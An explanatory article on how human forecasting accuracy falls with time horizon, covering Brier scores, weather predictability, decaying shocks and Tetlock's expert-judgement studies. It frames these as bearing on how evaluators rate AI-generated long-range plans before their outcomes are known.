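# How human forecasting accuracy falls with time horizon, and what that means for judging AI plans

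## How forecasts are scored, and why AI plans raise the question

Forecasting accuracy is how closely predictions match what later happens. It usually falls as the forecast horizon, the time between a forecast and the outcome it is about, gets longer. Psychologists, political scientists and economists have measured this decline in experiments, surveys of experts, forecasting tournaments and the records of economic institutions. How fast accuracy falls depends heavily on the kind of question. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers train and select AI systems partly by having someone judge the systems' outputs, and some outputs have consequences that arrive years after the judgement.

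Suppose a city asks an AI system how to revive its old harbour district. The system returns two five-year plans, one that spends most of the budget on a tram line and one on grants for small firms. An official must reward one of them today. The official can check that the sums add up, that the grants are legal and that the tram fits the streets. The city wants the plans to bring jobs, but the official cannot yet check how many people will work in the district in five years.

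### How a rating becomes a reward

The simplest use of the official's verdict is to pick a plan. The AI system might draft twenty candidates. The official, or a second model that imitates the official's ratings, scores each one, and the city carries out the plan with the highest score. Choosing a plan this way does not change the AI system.

In training, a developer collects thousands of judgements about which of two plans is better and uses them to fit a reward model, which gives higher scores to the sort of plan people preferred. In the standard version, a one-point lead means that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring plan about 73% of the time. The AI system then writes new plans, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the system's parameters so that plans like the high-scoring ones become more likely. In both selection and training, the evaluator (the person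 or model whose judgement decides the selection or becomes the reward) judges the plan before the first tram runs.

The rating is therefore used in place of an outcome that nobody has seen. Part of it covers things that can be checked now, such as the plan's arithmetic, and checking them may well be easier than writing the plan. The rest is a forecast. An official who prefers the tram because it will bring more jobs is making a prediction, even without writing down a probability.

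AI systems can now do work of this size. METR, a nonprofit that tests them, measures a model's task-completion time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the time a human expert needs for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements with a new set of longer tasks. Recent models can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, though most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

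METR calls this number a "time horizon", which is easily confused with the forecast horizon. The working week here measures the amount of skilled human work in a task. Models usually finish that work several times faster than people do, and its effects can last far longer than the work takes either of them. A planner might draft the harbour scheme in a week, but the tram line might run for fifty years.

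The models are also strongest on tasks where the evaluator can check the answer without foresight, such as writing a program that must pass tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) with the gains in coding and mathematics, where automatic checks exist. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and both are true of a five-year plan for a harbour district.

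### Predicting the world and predicting a difference

A state forecast is a prediction of what the world will be like at a given time, while a causal forecast is a prediction of the difference an action will make, compared with not taking it. David Rhys Bernard drew this distinction, under slightly different names, in a proposal on the funding site Manifund, *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*. He argued that people who want to improve the world need causal forecasts, but that almost all forecasting research has dealt with state forecasts.

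State forecasts can be inaccurate when causal forecasts are accurate, and vice versa. In an invented example, the harbour district has 10,000 jobs today. In five years it would have 11,500 with the tram, 11,200 with the grants and 11,000 with neither, because the whole region is growing. The tram's effect is therefore 500 jobs and the grants' effect is 200. One official, too hopeful about the region, predicts 12,000, 11,700 and 11,500. All three state forecasts are 500 too high, but both causal forecasts are exactly right, so the official picks the better plan. A colleague predicts 11,300 with the tram and 11,350 with the grants. Both state forecasts are within 2% of the truth, but they put the grants ahead of the tram, so the colleague picks the worse plan.

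Causal forecasts are also harder to score. If the city builds the tram, it can score the state forecast by counting the jobs in five years. But it can never observe how many jobs the grants would have brought, or how many would have come anyway. Researchers can estimate such effects with randomised trials, which compare many people or places that received a treatment with similar ones that did not, but the city has only one harbour, so it cannot run such a trial. Most of the evidence on forecast horizons comes from state forecasts, so it applies to the choice between plans mainly by analogy.

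### The Brier score

When a forecast takes the form of a probability, a single outcome can hardly prove it right or wrong. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance has allowed for its not happening. Researchers therefore average over many forecasts, most often with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For one yes-or-no question it is

(f − x)²

where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. (Some tournaments add the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every number.)

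A forecaster who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. If the forecaster is well calibrated, nine in ten of these events happen, and the expected score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. A well-calibrated forecaster who says 80% has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

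In general, if the true chance of an event is p, a forecaster who says f expects a score of

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term comes from the event's uncertainty, and no choice of f can remove it. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero only when f equals p. Someone who believes 80% but says 100% to sound decisive expects a score of 0.20 instead of 0.16. Statisticians call a scoring rule like this one "proper" because forecasters do best by reporting what they believe.

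The Brier score barely penalises forecasters for ignoring rare disasters. If one harbour plan in a hundred would bankrupt the city, an evaluator who always says 0% has an expected score of 0.0100, compared with 0.0099 for one who correctly says 1%. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a forecaster who says 0% for something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues recommend it in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* where the aim is to avoid missing catastrophes, but they still use the Brier score as their main measure, as most of the field does.

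### Calibration, resolution and the base rate

Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. In each year, specialists and other well-informed people estimated how likely each country on a list was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. Of the 42 entries on the two lists, 5 (12%) were countries that did so within 25 years. Those five entries were India, which was on one list, and Pakistan and North Korea, which were on both.

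That 12% is the base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind happen. A forecaster who knows only the base rate and says 12% for every country has an expected score of 0.12 × 0.88² + 0.88 × 0.12², or about 0.106. This is much better than the 0.16 of the calibrated forecaster who says 80%, yet it takes no skill, since the forecaster rates Sweden and Pakistan the same. Because it is easy to score well on rare events, a Brier score means little to a reader who does not know the base rate of the questions.

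A good score depends on both calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Resolution, or discrimination, is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. If 12% of the events happen, a forecaster who says 12% every time has perfect calibration but no resolution.

Now take 100 countries of which 12 will go nuclear, and a second forecaster who knows something about them. This one says 50% for 20 countries, of which 10 go nuclear, and 2.5% for the other 80, of which 2 do. The calibration is again perfect, but the score drops to about 0.070. A standard decomposition accounts for the improvement:

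Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, and here it is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.106. Resolution is the average squared distance between the frequency in each group of forecasts and the base rate. For the second forecaster, it is 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.12)² + 0.8 × (0.025 − 0.12)² = 0.036. Subtracting this from the uncertainty gives 0.070.

The real forecasters differed in this way. Averaged over all three horizons, the specialists on nuclear proliferation scored 0.034 and the others 0.057. Their calibration errors were nearly the same, at 0.002 and 0.003, but the specialists' resolution was 0.046, twice the others' 0.023. Almost all of the specialists' advantage therefore came from telling the countries apart.

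An official choosing between harbour plans needs to be able to tell which ones are more likely to meet their targets. If 30% of such plans meet their targets and the official gives every plan a 30% chance, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help the official choose between the plans.

### Three ways of being no better

A baseline is a simple rule that a forecast must beat to show skill. Tetlock and colleagues used three of them. Their results for the nuclear questions at 25 years were:

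| Rule or group | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| Always 0% ("no change") | 0.12 |
| Always the base rate | 0.10 |
| Non-specialists | 0.08 |
| Proliferation specialists | 0.05 |

A forecaster who scored 0.11 on questions with a 12% base rate would have done far better than chance, slightly better than predicting no change, and slightly worse than repeating the base rate. A headline could accurately report any one of these comparisons.

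"No better than chance" is the most damning result, since it means the forecasts were worth no more than a coin toss. A forecaster who did "no better than the base rate" may still have scored well, but their knowledge of particular cases added nothing to knowing how often such things happen. The meaning of "no better than no change" depends on how much things changed. Predicting no change is hard to beat where things seldom change, as with national borders, and easy to beat where there is a steady trend, as with the population of a growing city. Forecasters of quantities such as economic growth try to beat similar rules, like repeating the latest figure or giving the past average.

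The base-rate rule in the table had an unfair advantage, because the researchers calculated its 12% from the outcomes, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. Beating such a rule is an achievement, and forecasters who narrowly lose to it might still have beaten any rule available at the time.

Confusion between these findings has shaped experts' public reputation. Tetlock's best-known study, the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, reported that experts struggled to beat extrapolated base rates when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Some readers took this to mean that experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock and colleagues reject that reading and add that the book contained no direct data on whether forecasting beyond three or five years is futile.

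Baselines matter even more when comparing scores across horizons, because the base rate changes with the horizon. An event with a steady 1% chance each year has a 4.9% chance of happening within 5 years and a 22% chance within 25. A forecaster who states exactly those probabilities can expect a Brier score of 0.047 at 5 years and a worse one, 0.173, at 25, despite knowing just as much about the event at both horizons. In the nuclear data, the specialists' score worsened from 0.02 at 5 years to 0.05 at 25, while the score of the base-rate rule worsened from 0.02 to 0.10. The specialists therefore did no better than the rule at 5 years but had half its error at 25. The 5-year comparison depends on a single event, Pakistan's tests of 1998, so the exact ratio deserves little trust. Still, a Brier score that worsens with the horizon can reflect a higher base rate as well as weaker foresight, and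 only a baseline for each horizon can separate the two.

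## Why distant outcomes are harder to predict

### Small errors that grow

Distant outcomes are harder to predict partly because small errors about the present grow over time. Weather is a clear example, since forecasters know the physical laws well and can check every forecast within days. *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (Lorenz, 1982) explains that two slightly different states of the atmosphere can develop into quite different weather, even though both follow the same laws. Observations never measure the present state exactly, so a forecaster cannot tell which of many nearly identical states is the real one, or which of many very different states will follow.

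Meteorologists measure the speed of this divergence by the time a small error takes to double. Edward Lorenz's own model of 1965, which described the atmosphere with only 28 numbers, gave about four days. Jule Charney and colleagues settled on five days in 1966, and a more detailed model gave three days in 1969. For the 1982 paper, Lorenz took 100 days of forecasts from the European weather centre and compared forecasts for the same date that had started on different days. They drifted apart at a rate that implied a doubling time of 2.4 days for small errors. Lorenz described the growth of an error E with the equation

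dE/dt = aE − bE²

The first term makes small errors double at a steady rate. The second slows that growth as errors get larger and stops it when the forecast is no better than a randomly chosen state of the atmosphere.

If errors double every three days, halving the error in today's observations extends useful forecasts by only three days. Better instruments could keep adding three days indefinitely if small-scale weather did not set a limit. Errors about thunderstorms and gusts double within hours or minutes and spread to larger patterns. In *Climatic Predictability* (1975), Lorenz estimated that after a day or so, these small-scale errors produce errors in the larger patterns of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind. Those errors then double every three days, just as errors in the initial observations of those patterns would.

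Forecasting range can have a limit even if observations of the weather keep getting more detailed. For illustration, suppose the first increase in detail adds three days of range, and each later increase adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … days, and their total never exceeds six. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, concluded that an observer could not distinguish some deterministic systems of this kind from random ones.

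The limit on daily weather forecasts is usually put at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to Charney's five-day error-doubling time and lists later estimates from about 15 to 23 days. Forecasts have moved closer to the limit. In 1982 Lorenz thought that ten-day forecasts could become as good as seven-day forecasts were then. By 2019 reliable forecasts for the mid-latitudes reached nine or ten days, according to Penn State, whose researchers expected new technology to add another four or five.

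How far ahead weather can be predicted is still in dispute. Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of past forecasts until the forecasts matched the weather that followed, and the adjusted forecasts had useful skill for 27.5 days. The adjustment required knowing the later weather, so it is unclear whether forecasters could find such starting conditions in time. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest that errors in large weather patterns, as well as those that spread up from the smallest, often limit regional forecasts. Another puzzle is that AI weather models can forecast about nine days ahead without reproducing the explosive growth of tiny errors (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*).

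All these figures are for the weather on a particular day. Averages may be predictable further ahead, because slowly changing conditions such as sea surface temperature influence them. Lorenz suggested in 1975 that forecasters might be able to predict yearly averages two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred.

Whether societies behave like the atmosphere is an open question. Tetlock and colleagues describe a sceptical camp that thinks tiny disturbances can change the course of history, and a more hopeful one that thinks feedback often pulls a disturbed society back towards where it was. The weather shows that hard limits on foresight can exist, but the two-week figure comes from the physics of air and can't be used to estimate how far ahead anyone can forecast jobs.

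### Shocks that accumulate

Even a forecaster who knew the present perfectly would lose accuracy with time, because new things keep happening. Suppose that in an average year 10% of the harbour district's offices stand empty, but today 20% do. Each year the district keeps a share ρ (the Greek letter rho) of its deviation from the average, and an unforeseeable shock, such as a large firm's arrival or bankruptcy, changes the deviation further. If y is the deviation and ε is the shock,

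y(next year) = ρ × y(this year) + ε

The deviation after h years is what remains of today's deviation, ρ^h × y(today), plus what remains of the shocks since then. The shocks average zero, so the best forecast is ρ^h × y(today). With ρ = 0.8, the forecast vacancy rate is 18% in one year, 13.3% in five and 11.1% in ten.

Let V be the variance of y, meaning its average squared distance from the long-run average. Always forecasting that average gives a mean squared error of V. The forecast ρ^h × y(today) has a variance of ρ^(2h) × V, because multiplying a quantity by ρ^h multiplies its variance by the square of ρ^h. The shocks account for the remaining (1 − ρ^(2h)) × V, which is the forecast's mean squared error. A forecast h years ahead therefore explains a share ρ^(2h) of the variance in y.

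| Share of deviation kept each year (ρ) | Explained 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 11% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 60% | 36% |

The content horizon is the point beyond which a forecast is no more accurate than the long-run average. Galbraith (1999), in *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series*, defined a forecast's content as the proportion by which its mean squared error is lower than that of always forecasting the average. For the vacancy rate, this is ρ^(2h) if the forecaster knows ρ. This never reaches zero, so Galbraith also used thresholds. Content stays at or above 5% for six periods when ρ is 0.8, but for only one when ρ is 0.4. By the same formula, it does so for 29 periods when ρ is 0.95. In practice, forecasters must estimate ρ from limited data, and in Galbraith's simulations, errors in those estimates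 could make very long-range forecasts slightly worse than the average.

The content horizon economists measure varies widely between variables, and it also depends on how a variable is defined. Galbraith and Tkacz (2007) point out in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?* that inflation over the past twelve months is typically more predictable than inflation in a single month, because each month's twelve-month figure shares eleven months with the previous one.

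Some variables follow a random walk, in which ρ is 1 and shocks never fade. They have no long-run average to return to, and so no content horizon in Galbraith's sense. The best forecast at every horizon is "no change", and its mean squared error grows in proportion to the number of years, so the typical error is five times as large at 25 years as at one. Forecasters often cannot tell from a few decades of data whether ρ is 0.95 or 1, but at 100 years the typical error is about three times the one-year error if ρ is 0.95, and ten times if it is 1.

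A steady trend is much easier to forecast. If a city grows by 2,000 people a year, apart from fluctuations that don't carry over from one year to the next, someone who knows the trend can forecast its population as accurately 25 years ahead as one year ahead. But overestimating the growth by 200 people a year would add 1,000 people to the forecast for five years ahead and 5,000 to the forecast for 25 years ahead.

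### Risks that add up

Many long-range questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. If an event has the same chance p of happening each year, regardless of what happened before, it fails to happen for T years with probability (1 − p)^T. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^T

A risk of 1% a year comes to 22% over 25 years and 63% over 100.

Tetlock and colleagues describe two mistakes people make when converting a yearly risk into a risk over a longer period. Some add up the yearly chances, so a 1% yearly risk becomes 100% over a century. The error is obvious for a 5% yearly risk over 25 years, where addition gives 125% and the correct answer is 72%. Others average the yearly chances, so a 1% yearly risk stays at 1% over a century. The forecasters in the nuclear and border study came closer to the formula than to simple addition, but most of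 those who saw a substantial risk in the first five years raised their estimates too little for longer periods. By the formula, a 10% chance within five years implies 19% within ten and 41% within 25.

A forecaster can have good reasons to give a lower probability than the formula does. The risk might be falling, or its size might be unknown. Suppose a new flood barrier is equally likely to be sound, with no risk of failure, or flawed, with a 2% risk each year. The chance of failure is 1% in the first year and 43% over a century. A constant 1% annual risk would give 63% over a century, but here each decade without a failure makes it more likely that the barrier is sound.

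Cumulative risk also means that accuracy need not fall steadily with the horizon. If an event has a known risk of 1% a year, the best possible forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.047 at five years, 0.232 at 100 years and 0.047 again at 300 years. The score improves again because the event has a 95% chance of having happened by then, although the year in which it happens is no easier to predict.

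### Judges who seldom learn the result

People also make errors that a perfect judge would avoid, and long horizons make those errors harder to correct. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that reliable intuition requires surroundings that offer regular signs of what is coming, and long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Experienced fire commanders can have both, but Kahneman and Klein thought that long-term political forecasting lacked even the regular signs.

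People get fewer chances to learn from long-range forecasts than from short-range ones. A weather forecaster finds out each morning whether yesterday's forecast was right. An official who judges five-year plans, and waits for the results before changing method, gets eight rounds of learning in a 40-year career, or only one if the plans run for 25 years. Judging many plans at once helps less than it might, because a single recession can spoil them all. The feedback is also unclear. For example, counting the jobs in a city after a tram line opens doesn't show how many of them are due to the tram.

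Tetlock and colleagues also expected the value of expertise to depend on feedback. The proliferation specialists in their study could have seen few 25-year forecasts resolve, but they still beat the base rate at that horizon. Knowing how countries acquire nuclear weapons may have made up for the lack of practice.

### When the effect itself washes out

An evaluator may know less about a plan's effect at longer horizons, but the effect itself may also shrink, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose that grants to small firms immediately lower the harbour's vacancy rate by 5 percentage points. With ρ = 0.8, the effect is 1.6 points after five years and 0.5 after ten. Later shocks make the vacancy rate hard to predict, but they would move it by the same amount with or without the grants. The evaluator can therefore still predict the grants' effect exactly, even when a forecast of the vacancy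 rate itself has become almost uninformative.

If the vacancy rate followed a random walk, forecasts of the rate itself would keep getting worse over time, but the grants would still change it by the full 5 points after 25 years. In a chaotic system, a small push can change everything that follows, but nobody can predict in which direction. Real plans are more complicated than any of these cases, because the official does not know the size of the first effect or the value of ρ, and grants might work in a boom but fail in a slump.

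In 1975, Lorenz drew a related distinction between two kinds of climate prediction. Predictions of the "first kind" are about which conditions will occur when. Those of the "second kind" are about, for example, how the climate would differ if carbon dioxide doubled, which is close to a causal forecast. A scientist might be able to answer that question without being able to predict any particular winter. Lorenz also warned that slow natural swings in the climate make the first kind of prediction easier but the second kind harder, because even a simulated century may be a poor sample of the long-run climate during such a swing.

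In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney built a model of fading effects to test longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the far future. Tarsney distinguishes two objections to that view. The "control challenge" is that nothing people can do now would make a large and lasting difference, even if they were as well informed as possible. The "epistemic challenge" is that some available actions might make such a difference, but people cannot tell which ones.

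In the model, an action raises the probability that the world starts out in a better state, and later events can cancel the difference. A flood might destroy the harbour's tram line, so that the city ends up without a tram whatever the official chose. Or a later council might have built the line anyway, so that the city would have ended up with one. Tarsney calls events of both sorts "exogenous nullifying events". If they arrive at an average rate of r a year, the chance that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt), and the expected value of the action is

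q × ∫ v(t) × e^(−rt) dt

Here q is the increase in the probability of the better state, and v(t) is how much better that state is, per year, at time t. If r is 5% a year, the difference has a 78% chance of lasting five years, a 29% chance of lasting 25, and less than a 1% chance of lasting 100. Tarsney applies the model to a million-dollar grant for reducing the risk of human extinction, starts counting a thousand years from now, and considers much lower values of r. The results depend more on r than on any other number in the model, and r is the hardest to estimate.

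Tarsney acknowledges that the model does not formally separate the two challenges. The rate r might be high because the world erases such differences, or because people cannot identify the ones that would last. Tarsney finds the second explanation more plausible. Someone who knew the chances of every outcome could search through every action available to a person and would almost certainly find some with lasting benefits. One such action might be writing a book of instructions for the people in power, with enough correct predictions and new discoveries to convince them to follow it.

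Tarsney thinks the distinction between effects that fade and effects that last but can't be predicted makes little practical difference, since people must act on the knowledge they have. It matters more to someone deciding how far to trust a rating. If the effects of the tram and the grants both vanish within ten years, an official loses nothing by ignoring the years after that. If the effects last but the official can't tell which plan's are better, the later years may matter more than the first ten, and the rating contains no information about them. Better evidence about those later years could improve the choice only if the effects last.

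### Why the rate has to be measured

None of these arguments shows how fast accuracy declines. Lorenz made the same point about the atmosphere, where theory guarantees that predictability is eventually lost but does not show how quickly. The doubling time, ρ, p and r depend on the variable being forecast, and the timescales they imply range from minutes for a thunderstorm to centuries for some institutions.

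Extrapolating from a decline measured over short horizons can also mislead. Suppose half the variance in a district's employment comes from a fast component with ρ = 0.4 and half from a slow one with ρ = 0.95, and that a forecaster can observe both. Forecasts then explain 53% of the variance at one year and 30% at five. A researcher who measured only the first year and assumed a single ρ would expect 4% at five years. Researchers therefore need forecasts of each kind of question that have run for five, ten or 25 years.

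## Expert judgement over one to twenty-five years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected the best-known set of such forecasts. Over almost twenty years, he asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living how likely various events were. He published the results, covering 82,361 forecasts, in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts typically had a doctorate and had worked in their field for 12 years on average, according to Collins's review of the book, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*.

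### What the experts had to predict

Questions usually had three possible answers. For example, a government might lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or a country's growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts rated each answer from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10, which gave Tetlock a probability for each answer.

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes the project's methods. Each expert made forecasts about four countries, two within their specialty and two outside it. There were about 17 questions per country and each required three probabilities, so an expert who answered everything gave roughly 200. The questions asked for forecasts of future states rather than causal effects. They covered about 60 countries and ranged from coups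 and elections to tax rates, inflation and military spending.

Tetlock asked about taxes, growth and inflation two and five years ahead, military spending five and ten years ahead, and national borders ten and 25 years ahead. By 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. The book therefore compares "short-term" forecasts of one or two years with "long-term" forecasts of mostly three to five years, and applying its findings to longer horizons requires extrapolation.

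### Chimps, students and simple rules

Tetlock's most famous comparison was between experts and a dart-throwing chimpanzee, meaning a forecaster who gives each of the three answers a one-third chance. Tetlock and Gardner, in *How to see the future and know it when you see it*, call this a baseline that some people can't beat. As a group, the experts beat it only narrowly. They did about as well on other people's specialties as on their own, and years of experience made no difference. Rules that simply predicted more of the same did better than the experts, and statistical models did much better. But the experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, which Collins points out people rarely mention when they discuss the book.

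The experts differed widely around these averages. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* describes two overlapping groups, one that would have lost soundly to the chimp and another that would have beaten it, and sometimes the extrapolation rule, though not by a wide margin. Tetlock called the weaker forecasters hedgehogs because they applied one big idea to everything, and the stronger ones foxes because they drew on many smaller ideas and distrusted grand theories.

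Some hedgehogs argued that Tetlock's questions came due too soon to test what they knew, because the world's long-run direction is clear even though single events are hard to foresee. However, the hedgehogs held opposing ideologies and expected different futures, so at most a few of them could have been right about the long run. Their disagreement doesn't settle whether anyone can forecast long-run trends, but it shows that confidence in such a forecast is poor evidence that it is correct.

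The economist Bryan Caplan objected that the comparison with the chimp was unfair to the experts, because Tetlock's questions were hard and the answer options left out the foolish ones. No question, for example, let the chimp predict growth of a million per cent. Collins accepts the point but thinks the experts should have to beat simple extrapolation, which they failed to do. In their partial defence, they were filling in a survey, probably off the top of their heads and with nothing at stake.

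More thought did not always help, however. In one exercise, Tetlock asked experts to judge detailed scenarios for the break-up of Canada, with different combinations of election results, referendums and economic trouble. The probabilities for all the scenarios should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58, and 2.09 for the foxes. Each scenario seemed plausible once it was spelled out. When the experts scaled their answers back to a total of 1, the foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. A five-year plan is also a detailed story about the future, so an evaluator who reads one closely could overestimate its probability in the same way, though Tetlock did not test plans.

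The experts also learned less from their results than they should have. Tetlock calculated how much each surprise should have changed their beliefs, given the odds they had stated beforehand. Foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of that amount and hedgehogs by 19%. Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had.

### The claim about five years

In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that in this research "the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out". They added that there was no evidence anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the very obvious and occasional lucky hits.

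The claim also appears in other forms. Farnam Street's *The truth is that prediction is hard often impossible* quotes an article Tetlock co-wrote, in which most experts do only marginally better than the chimp at five years. The Norwegian defence research institute FFI (2021) wrote that the experts struggled to beat guessing on questions three to five years ahead. Either statement could easily become the common summary that experts do no better than chance after five years.

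"Toward chance" gives the direction of the change but not its size. Muehlhauser looked up the scores in the book, which Open Philanthropy published with his article:

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the expert's specialty, short-term | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Inside the expert's specialty, long-term | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Outside it, short-term | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Outside it, long-term | 0.020 | 0.021 |

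Calibration error is an average squared gap, so its square root gives the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Inside their specialties, the experts were off by about 15 percentage points at short range and 16 at long range. Discrimination is another name for resolution, and higher is better. Tetlock explains that a score of 0.01 means the forecasts predicted about 6% of the variation in outcomes, so the experts predicted about 16% at short range and 13% at long range. From short to long range, they lost about a fifth of their discrimination and very little calibration. Outside their specialties, their calibration was slightly better at long range than at short range.

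Muehlhauser concluded that accuracy declined towards chance, but by less than he had assumed when he first heard the claim. The experts were never far from chance. A forecaster beats a constant forecast of the base rate on the Brier score if discrimination is larger than calibration error. Inside their specialties, the experts were slightly ahead of that baseline at short range (by 0.004) and slightly behind it at long range (by 0.005). On these figures, the experts had little foresight even one or two years ahead, and that foresight did not drop sharply at year five.

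This calculation is rough, partly because the short-term and long-term forecasts covered somewhat different topics. Questions on military spending, for example, had a horizon of at least five years, so they counted only as long-term. Some of the difference between the rows may therefore come from the topics rather than the horizon.

Scores at two horizons also give little evidence about accuracy at longer ones, because a decline by a constant amount and a decline by a constant proportion fit them equally well. Suppose the typical short-term forecast ran for a year and a half and the typical long-term one for four years. If the experts' discrimination fell by the same amount with each added year, it would reach zero for forecasts about 13 years ahead. If it fell by the same proportion, they would still have more than 40% of their short-term discrimination at ten years.

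Tetlock and colleagues now describe the book more cautiously. They note that it had no data on whether longer-range forecasting is futile, and they report that accuracy fell at different rates depending on the region, period and variable. During the Brexit debate, some people cited the book as a reason to ignore expert opinion. Tetlock called that a "somewhat dangerous misreading" in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*.

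### The forecasts that came due in 2022

The 1988 and 1997 forecasts about new nuclear powers were also part of Tetlock's project. He had asked small groups a few longer-range questions, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and by 2022 it was possible to score the answers on nuclear weapons and national borders. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly but do change. This avoided questions that are hopeless to predict, such as who will be president of the United States in 25 years, and ones that are too easy, such as whether Iceland will build a bomb.

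In 1988, four of the 13 forecasters counted as specialists on nuclear proliferation because they agreed that a good part of their career had involved nuclear weapons or their spread. In 1997, specialists had to have written about their subject. Eleven people qualified on proliferation and nine on borders, including some who qualified on both. The other forecasters were well-educated generalists.

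Only the 1997 group answered the border questions, which were about whether part of a country would break away and win recognition from at least one other state, or whether force or negotiation would move the border between two states. The 40 cases included Canada, Spain, Taiwan, and India and Pakistan, which both claim Kashmir. By 2022, borders had changed in nine of the cases (23%). For example, Sudan had split, and the border between Russia and Ukraine had moved.

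The Brier scores were:

| Subject and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always the base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always the base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

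Proliferation specialists had a lower average error than the other forecasters on proliferation (0.034 against 0.057), but border specialists did no better than the others on borders. The specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both groups still beat the base-rate rule on borders, with about a third less error at five and ten years but only about a tenth less at 25.

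The Brier score rose by about 0.005 a year on borders and 0.002 on nuclear weapons, so error grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders. Because both figures are rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.7. Between the five-year and 25-year horizons, the base-rate rule's score worsened by 0.08 on both subjects, so rising base rates do not explain the difference. The proliferation specialists' score worsened by only 0.03, so they improved relative to the rule, while the border forecasters' score worsened by 0.09, slightly more than the rule's.

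The probabilities show a similar pattern. At five years, the proliferation specialists gave an average chance of 58% to the entries that went nuclear and 3% to the rest. At 25 years, the averages were 72% and 9%, so the gap widened from 55 to 63 percentage points. On borders, the gap for the non-specialists was 33 points at five years, 39 at ten and 27 at 25. By this measure, the specialists could tell future nuclear powers from other countries at least as well over 25 years as over five, although the five-year figure depends entirely on Pakistan.

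Proliferation specialists slightly overestimated the overall risk at 25 years, but the other forecasters overestimated it more. Tetlock and colleagues had expected the specialists to exaggerate the danger they study. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear within a given period, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other forecasters. On borders, both groups expected too little change.

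Tetlock and colleagues suggest that expertise helped in forecasting nuclear proliferation but not border changes because the causes of proliferation are better understood. Building a bomb takes well-known physics and engineering, and a short list of questions may capture most of what the specialists knew: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it fears for its existence, and whether alliances could reassure it or sanctions or aid could change its mind. In 1997 one forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Political scientists have no equally dependable account of when a region will secede. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it.

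Combining several people's forecasts also improved accuracy, and it helped most at 25 years. At that range, a simple average did slightly better than a more elaborate method for pooling different people's knowledge. Tetlock and colleagues think this may be because long-range forecasters disagree mainly through random error, which averaging removes. Averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone makes, such as overestimating how stable borders are.

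### Few forecasters and a single history

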